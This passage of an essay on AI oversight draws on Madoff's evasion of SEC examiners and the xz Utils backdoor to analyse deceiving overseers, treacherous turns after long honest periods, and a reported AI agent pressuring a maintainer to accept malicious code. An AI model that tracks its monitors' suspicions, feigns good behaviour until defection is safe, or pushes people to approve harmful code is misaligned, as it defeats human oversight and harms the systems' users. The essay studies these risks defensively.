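Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York stock trader, confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. David Kotz, the Inspector General of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated how the SEC had missed the fraud. Kotz (2009) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992. One listed about 30 warning signs under the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations related to Madoff's investment business but did not verify his trading with an independent third party in any of them.

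Madoff paid close attention to what the examiners suspected. In the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz said that Madoff had tried to keep the examiners focused on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order, and away from the real issue. According to The Daily Beast's *Catch Me If You Can*, he angrily raised front-running himself when they asked for documents he didn't want to provide. He also told them he was on the short list to be the next SEC chairman.

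Madoff sometimes knew more about the SEC's work than its own staff did. Two offices were examining him at the same time without knowing about each other, and Madoff himself told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. In December 2005 he phoned executives of Fairfield Greenwich, a fund that invested its clients' money with him, to advise them on answering the SEC's questions. "You don't have to be too brilliant with these guys," he said, in a recording that CNN's *Madoff* (2009) quotes. Fairfield Greenwich denied that it had tailored its answers, according to InvestmentNews' *Firm rejects Madoff charges by Massachusetts regulator*.

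This was suspicion tracking, kept up for years, as step 5 would predict. But it is much less clear that the tracking made the fraud last, because Madoff often lied badly. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports that he told examiners he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also claimed to have stopped trading options as part of his strategy, which contradicted press reports and one of the complaints. Kotz found that examiners repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions and either ignored them or accepted his explanations.

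Madoff was also unprepared for the most obvious check, which was to compare his records with the Depository Trust Company's (DTC) own records of securities. In a prison interview with Kotz, summarised in Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an "Idiot"*, Madoff admitted that he had no fake DTC records ready and was astonished that the examiners never asked for any. In May 2006, investigators did ask which account he used to clear certain trades. "I thought it was the end game, over," he told Kotz, as the Lincoln Daily News reports, but nobody followed up on the number he gave them. Madoff was wrong about the examiners where it mattered most, because he expected them to be more thorough than they were.

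SEC examiners came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992, they wanted DTC records but got them from Madoff rather than DTC. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to go through. Kotz told the senators there would have been very little to go through, since Madoff wasn't making the trades. He agreed that a single letter or phone call could have exposed the fraud.

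If each of the five inquiries had had an independent 50% chance of finding the fraud, all five would have missed it only about 3% of the time. They more likely failed for the same reasons. Kotz thought that many staff couldn't believe Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, and that supervisors had defined the inquiries too narrowly and moved people on too soon. Madoff later told hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined him, so the failed inquiries made him look more honest, as clean rounds do for a strategic sender in a repeated game.

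The case weakens the objection about many witnesses, since there were plenty of them. Private firms with no power to demand documents looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. But Kotz found that nobody at the SEC had added up the complaints. (Madoff is an extreme example, of course. A Ponzi scheme that collapses after an ordinary check in its first year doesn't get a report of more than 450 pages.)

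### Years of honest work before one betrayal

Madoff had to lie continually because his customers expected regular statements. The backdoor in xz Utils, a free data-compression program included in many Linux systems, followed a different pattern. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the volunteer who maintained the program. Other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control, and over the next two years Jia Tan became a trusted co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with hidden code that could have given an attacker access to computers running it. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

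Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, discovered the backdoor while measuring the performance of a test system. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then the bad versions had reached mainly test and development editions of Linux, not the stable editions that most servers use.

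More careful review of Jia Tan's early work would probably have found little wrong with it, because most of the deception was about the contributor's intentions. Whoever ran the accounts that pressed the maintainer seems to have paid some attention to him as a person, but sending in good code for two years doesn't require a detailed model of anyone's mind. So the case supports the worry about one betrayal after a long honest period, at least up to the moment of release.

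The xz backdoor also shows that a betrayal can take time. The backdoor had to stay hidden until the software spread to important machines, but it was found after five weeks, before that could happen. During those weeks it was exposed to strangers who had many different reasons to look closely at their computers. Understanding the maintainer perfectly would not have helped against Freund, an engineer on another project who was puzzled by a half-second delay. He wasn't looking for a backdoor, so the discovery was partly luck. Successful backdoors that nobody has found are also missing from the record, so the known cases must make discovery look more likely than it is.

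According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, an AI agent in a cyber test pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

### What leaving out human models would change

Madoff's dealings with the SEC illustrate the manipulation that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to make harder by leaving out human models. A system that knew nothing about examiners couldn't work out that they suspected front-running, mention important friends or coach somebody else's answers. It would also do badly under follow-up questions. In the table above, it would stay in the column with a 5% risk per check, which protects overseers considerably over sixty checks but very little at a single check.

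Leaving out human models should also make it harder for a system to deliberately behave well until it is safe to stop. To do that, the system has to represent in some way that something can interfere with it and that this will later change. Shah's claim that a treacherous turn requires a model of people is plausible to that extent, but the model could be very simple. A system might learn that certain actions lead to a shutdown under certain conditions without any idea of what a person believes. The adversary that beat KataGo learned to exploit its opponent's replies with no concept of a player's mind.

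Other dangers would hardly change. Suppose a system with no knowledge of people designs a chemical plant with a dangerous fault, and the reviewers approve it because they lack the expertise to see the fault. The system didn't have to anticipate their reasoning. If the fault causes an explosion in the first week, the system has done the harm even though it could never have kept up a deception. Overseers who don't make the phone call would still be a problem, since most of the SEC staff's failures had little to do with how well Madoff understood them.

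To guard against these dangers, overseers need evidence that doesn't come from the system they are checking, as DTC's records would have been for Madoff's examiners, and they need to combine their suspicions. Both raise the chance that the first check exposes a deception, which matters most when there may not be a second. When an action can't be undone, overseers also need to limit how much a single approval allows. Approving a plant in stages, with an independent inspection before each one, gives them several checks instead of one and lets people learn from a fault while it is still small.
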